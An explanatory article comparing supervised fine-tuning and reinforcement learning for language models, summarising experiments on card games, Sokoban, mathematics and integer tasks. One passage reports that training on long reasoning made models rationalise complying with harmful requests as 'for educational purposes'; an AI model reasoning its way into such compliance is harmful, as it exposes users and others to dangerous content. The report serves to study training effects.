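OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide to the fine-tuning service the company is winding down, lists the best uses of SFT as classification, nuanced translation, output in a specific format and correcting failures to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* says that, for RL, the model must already succeed some of the time and the task should be hard to guess. Many labelling tasks would fail these conditions. With five labels, a model that reasons badly and picks at random earns the full reward a fifth of the time, and training reinforces the bad reasoning along with the correct guess. To make guessing harder, the guide suggests splitting classes into subclasses or turning multiple-choice questions into open ones.

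However, OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends RL for extracting facts from messy text into a fixed format, and for fine-grained labels that depend on complex rules. Each method is therefore recommended for some labelling and extraction tasks. Classifying a message such as "my parcel is late" takes no reasoning, but deciding whether an insurance claim falls under one of 40 exclusions may take a page of it, even though the output is one code.

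### A fixed result reached by free reasoning

A mathematics problem has one right result but usually many valid derivations. If the model has to write out a derivation, the SFT loss penalises every valid derivation other than the reference, much as it penalises good essays that differ from a reference essay. A reward that checks only the result gives every valid derivation a score of 1, but it gives the same score to any faulty derivation that reaches the right result.

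Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, isolated this in a small experiment. Their problems used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, with the digits replaced by arbitrary symbols so the 1.5-billion-parameter model could not rely on what it already knew. Each problem gave either the starting number or the result of several operations and asked for the other. Working forward through the operations and working backward from the end are both valid ways to solve either kind of problem, but forward is easier when the start is known and backward is easier when the result is known.

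After SFT on forward solutions only, the model solved almost all problems with a known start and 60–65% of the others. Training on backward solutions only gave roughly the reverse. Training on an even mixture did no better overall, at about 80%, because the model chose a direction at random and picked the harder one half the time. RL on longer problems then raised the mixed model to at least 95%, as it learned which direction suited each problem. The two single-direction models levelled off at about 60% and 50%.

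SFT copied the mixture without learning when each derivation works. RL never produced the direction missing from the SFT data. The design is somewhat unfair to SFT because the solutions in the mixture were assigned at random. A curator who knew which direction suited each problem could have chosen the references accordingly.

### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim against SFT on such tasks. The team trained models on a card game and on navigation through real streets, then tested them with changed rules or images. In the card game, the model combines the numbers on four cards into an expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL's gains carried over to the changed rules and images, while SFT did well on the version it had trained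 on and poorly on the others. The RL models had gone through SFT first, which the team found necessary to stabilise the output format.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and looked for its cause, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. SFT taught the model to answer with "up", "down", "left" or "right". When a new prompt told it to write 1, 2, 3 or 4 instead, its success rate fell to zero.

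The team then gave the model the new prompt but scored its answers by the old words. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 93% of the time, almost as often as on the original task. It could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the instructions. Every training prompt had contained the same instructions, so using them could not lower the loss.

To remedy this, the team varied the prompts. For each Sokoban example, the software picked four random words to name the moves and listed them in the prompt. Separately, the team added worked reasoning before each answer. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

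| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Moves renamed with random symbols | Larger grid, two boxes | Cards, face cards 11–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 6% |
| With varied prompts | 91% | 84% | 9% | 7% |
| With worked reasoning | 100% | 22% | 28% | 86% |
| With both | 100% | 100% | 40% | 89% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 55% | 10% | 80% |

Training on varied prompts let SFT models handle changed instructions, and training on worked reasoning helped them with harder puzzles. SFT with both beat RL in 27 of 28 comparisons across two models and two tasks.

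To vary the prompts, a developer has to anticipate what will vary in use. The RL runs may also have been weak, since Llama-3.1-8B trained with RL solved only 43% of the Sokoban puzzles it had trained on. Lin and colleagues took the worked reasoning from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained with RL on each task.

### Training long enough, on good solutions

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that some reported failures to generalize came from stopping training too early. They trained Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions and tested it on other subjects. After one pass through the data, mathematics had improved a lot, science and code only a little, and instruction following had worsened. With further training, most scores recovered and passed their starting level. After eight passes, accuracy on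 GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%.

Responses grew much longer at first, while the model repeatedly explored unproductive paths, and became shorter as accuracy recovered. A developer who sees very long responses early in training may therefore just need to train for longer.

The choice of solutions mattered as much as the length of training:

| Training data for Qwen3-14B | Science (GPQA) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Instructions (IFEval) | Open-ended chat (reward-model score) |
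|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% | 0.53 |
| Long worked solutions | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% | 1.42 |
| The same, with the reasoning removed | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% | 2.11 |
| Lower-quality solutions (NuminaMath) | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% | −0.45 |
| Worked solutions to an arithmetic game | 53.0% | 43.8% | 61.3% | 1.36 |

Training on solutions to even a simple arithmetic game improved performance in science and code. Ren and colleagues attribute this to habits such as checking steps and backtracking, which carry over between subjects. Training on only the final explanations, without the reasoning, gave the best scores for instruction following and chat, so the best data for tasks with fixed answers were not the best for open-ended responses. In their survey, Yu and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy on tasks with fixed answers peaks at an intermediate length of reasoning,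 which is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models.

The benefits depended on the model, since weaker models copied the length of the solutions without becoming much more accurate. Training on long reasoning also made models less safe. They sometimes justified complying with harmful requests, for example by reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes".

### Giving SFT as many responses as RL

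In most comparisons, SFT trains on one solution per problem while RL trains on many. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and measured its average score on 12 tasks outside mathematics, including science, planning and Chinese exams. RL sampled eight responses per problem. The SFT responses came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the model that RL had just produced.

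| Training | Examples | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RL | – | 43.8 |
| SFT, one correct solution, from Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, one correct solution, from the RL model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, one correct solution, 70% RL model and 30% Qwen3-14B | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT, matched responses, from Qwen3-14B | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT, matched responses, from the RL model | 138,264 | 43.7 |
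| SFT, matched responses, 90% RL model and 10% Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

SFT with one correct solution per problem matched RL on mathematics but fell behind on other tasks. Much of that gap comes from two of the 12 tasks, MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, RL scored 45.7 and SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1. Random guessing would score about 10, so the SFT model was probably failing to give its answer in a form the scoring software could read. On the other ten tasks, the 70/30 mixture averaged 44.5 and RL averaged 44.7. Training on one solution per problem may therefore have reduced the model's reasoning ability only a little, and mostly made its output format unreliable on unfamiliar tests.

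SFT matched RL when it was trained on as many responses. With only as many correct responses as RL had produced (39,623), SFT scored slightly below RL, and adding 98,641 responses with wrong final answers closed the gap. The wrong responses may have helped because much of their reasoning was usable, since two language models used as judges rated the intermediate steps as mostly sound in 82% and 91% of a sample. When Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 of the wrong responses with correct ones, the score did not improve (43.4). Wrong labels could not help a classifier in this way, because a label contains no intermediate steps.

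The 90/10 mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL, but the evidence suggests a tie more than a lead. The gap is about one standard error of the difference, each setup was trained only once, and the mixture was the best of several. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B, the best mixture was 50/50 and scored 42.6, compared with 42.5 for RL.

Extra computation does not explain the improvement, because training repeatedly on fewer responses, with total computation held about equal, gave lower scores. Repetition did help in Ren and colleagues' experiment, where eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000 for a fixed number of updates. But each problem appeared only once in their larger dataset, whereas each appeared about eight times, with different solutions, in the full dataset here. Both results fit the view that a model benefits from returning to a problem, and benefits more if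 the solution differs each time.

Hou and colleagues attribute the gain to rare methods. A language model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, such as parity arguments and generating functions. The data from the RL model covered 101 of these methods with one response per problem and 132 with eight. When the rarer methods were removed from the training data, the trained model solved only 40 MMLU-Pro questions with such methods, down from 108. This shows that the model uses the methods it has seen, but these questions are too few to account for much of the average score.

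They also prove, for a one-layer transformer with simplified data, that SFT generalises to methods that are common enough in its training data but not to very rare ones. In the same setting, RL gives all correct answers equal probability after one step. This result is more favourable to RL than what happens in practice, where training tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives.

### Where the solutions come from

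Most of the data behind SFT's best result came from a model that had already gone through RL. SFT scored 36.7 when it used only Qwen3-14B's responses, even with 138,264 of them. The two earlier replies also relied on RL. Lin and colleagues used an RL-trained model to write the reasoning, and Ren and colleagues used solutions from Qwen3-32B, which had also gone through RL. These experiments show that SFT can transfer what a model learned through RL to another copy of that model, but not that a developer could have skipped RL.

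Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested SFT without that help. The answer to each problem was a single whole number, found by filtering and transforming a range of integers and then, for example, counting those left. Chaudhry sampled 192 responses from Qwen3-4B to each of about 100 problems and used the correct ones for SFT. GRPO used the same problems and checking program. The comparison favored SFT in one respect, because Chaudhry searched nine combinations of SFT settings for each set of problems but used one existing recipe for GRPO.

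| Training problems | SFT on the model's own correct responses | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Only those the model sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% |

The starting model scored 67.3%, so SFT on the model's own correct responses hardly changed its accuracy. GRPO's gain came mostly from hard problems. The starting model solved 29% of those, the SFT versions 23–30% and the GRPO versions 41–58%. Easy problems dominated the SFT data because the model solved them more often. In the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses were for hard problems.

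The third row shows a test of a proposal that RL does better because it in effect selects its data, concentrating on problems the model solves only sometimes. For models that process images and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap. In Chaudhry's experiment, restricting SFT to problems the model sometimes solved did not help.

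Three rounds of sampling from the latest model and fine-tuning on its correct responses recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points between SFT and GRPO in the third row. The other 7.7 points come from the remaining differences between the methods, including GRPO's much more frequent sampling and its use of incorrect responses. The experiment covers one artificial task and one small model.

In a control run, GRPO training rewarded any response that stated a final answer, right or wrong. The share of responses with a proper answer line rose from 77% to 99%, and accuracy on randomly sampled responses rose from 42.5% to 60.3%. RL can therefore teach a format too, and some of the apparent gain in reasoning may come from better formatting. With greedy decoding, the same control scored slightly below the untrained model.

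In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and fine-tuned it on grade-school mathematics, using either one outside reference solution per problem or all of those available, about 23 on average. With one solution, RL solved more problems than SFT on the first attempt. With all of them, SFT matched RL on the first attempt and solved more problems when each model had 8 or 32 attempts. Having many references spreads SFT's target over several valid answers, as with the ten writers in the earlier example.

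RL was less effective on harder, competition-style problems until the team added more mathematics to the pretraining data. Whether it used one solution or many, SFT lowered average scores on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while RL left them almost unchanged. A combined method, which averaged the SFT and RL gradients at each step, maintained these scores and, among methods that used a single solution, solved the most problems within 32 attempts.

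### When supervised fine-tuning is adequate

SFT is the sensible default for producing a label, an extracted field or a fixed format if the references are correct and consistent and the model can produce the output without much reasoning. The training prompts should vary in the same ways as the prompts in use, such as in the names and order of the categories. A developer should also test the fine-tuned model on unrelated tasks, since training may have changed its performance on those too.

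For tasks that require reasoning, SFT is adequate when good worked solutions are available, preferably several per problem and from a model that already solves such problems reliably. The model being trained has to be strong enough to learn from them, and it often needs more than one pass over the data. When the only available solutions are the model's own, RL has generally worked better.

Sampling from a model before training helps in choosing between supervised fine-tuning and RL. Bansal and colleagues found that models that solved more problems within several attempts before RL also scored higher after it. Chaudhry's model got 42.5% of its individual samples right but solved 98 of 100 problems at least once in 64 attempts, and RL made many of those occasional successes reliable. A model that fails in all 64 attempts needs training on demonstrations before RL.

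Some open-ended tasks are narrow enough to resemble fixed-answer ones. A support desk may want every reply to open with the same greeting, name the next step in one sentence and close without an apology. This house style rules out most possible wordings, so SFT does little harm by making them less likely. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the result as a model that more reliably produces the desired style and content, and fine-tuning on a thousand examples had a large effect on how LIMA answered.

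One way to check whether a task has a fixed answer is to have two competent writers answer the same 20 prompts. If their replies are hard to tell apart, a single reference represents the acceptable responses fairly well. If the replies are good but different, the SFT loss will penalise many responses that readers would accept.

Style is also only part of a reply's quality. A reply in perfect house style can promise a refund within 30 days when the policy allows 14, and SFT gives that number no more weight than the greeting. A program can check such details separately. For the remaining qualities, the developer can sample eight replies per prompt from the fine-tuned model and ask readers to compare the best one with a typical one. If readers clearly prefer the best reply, filtered fine-tuning, preference training or RL could make such replies more common, but if they see little difference,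 a reward for whole responses would have little to reinforce.
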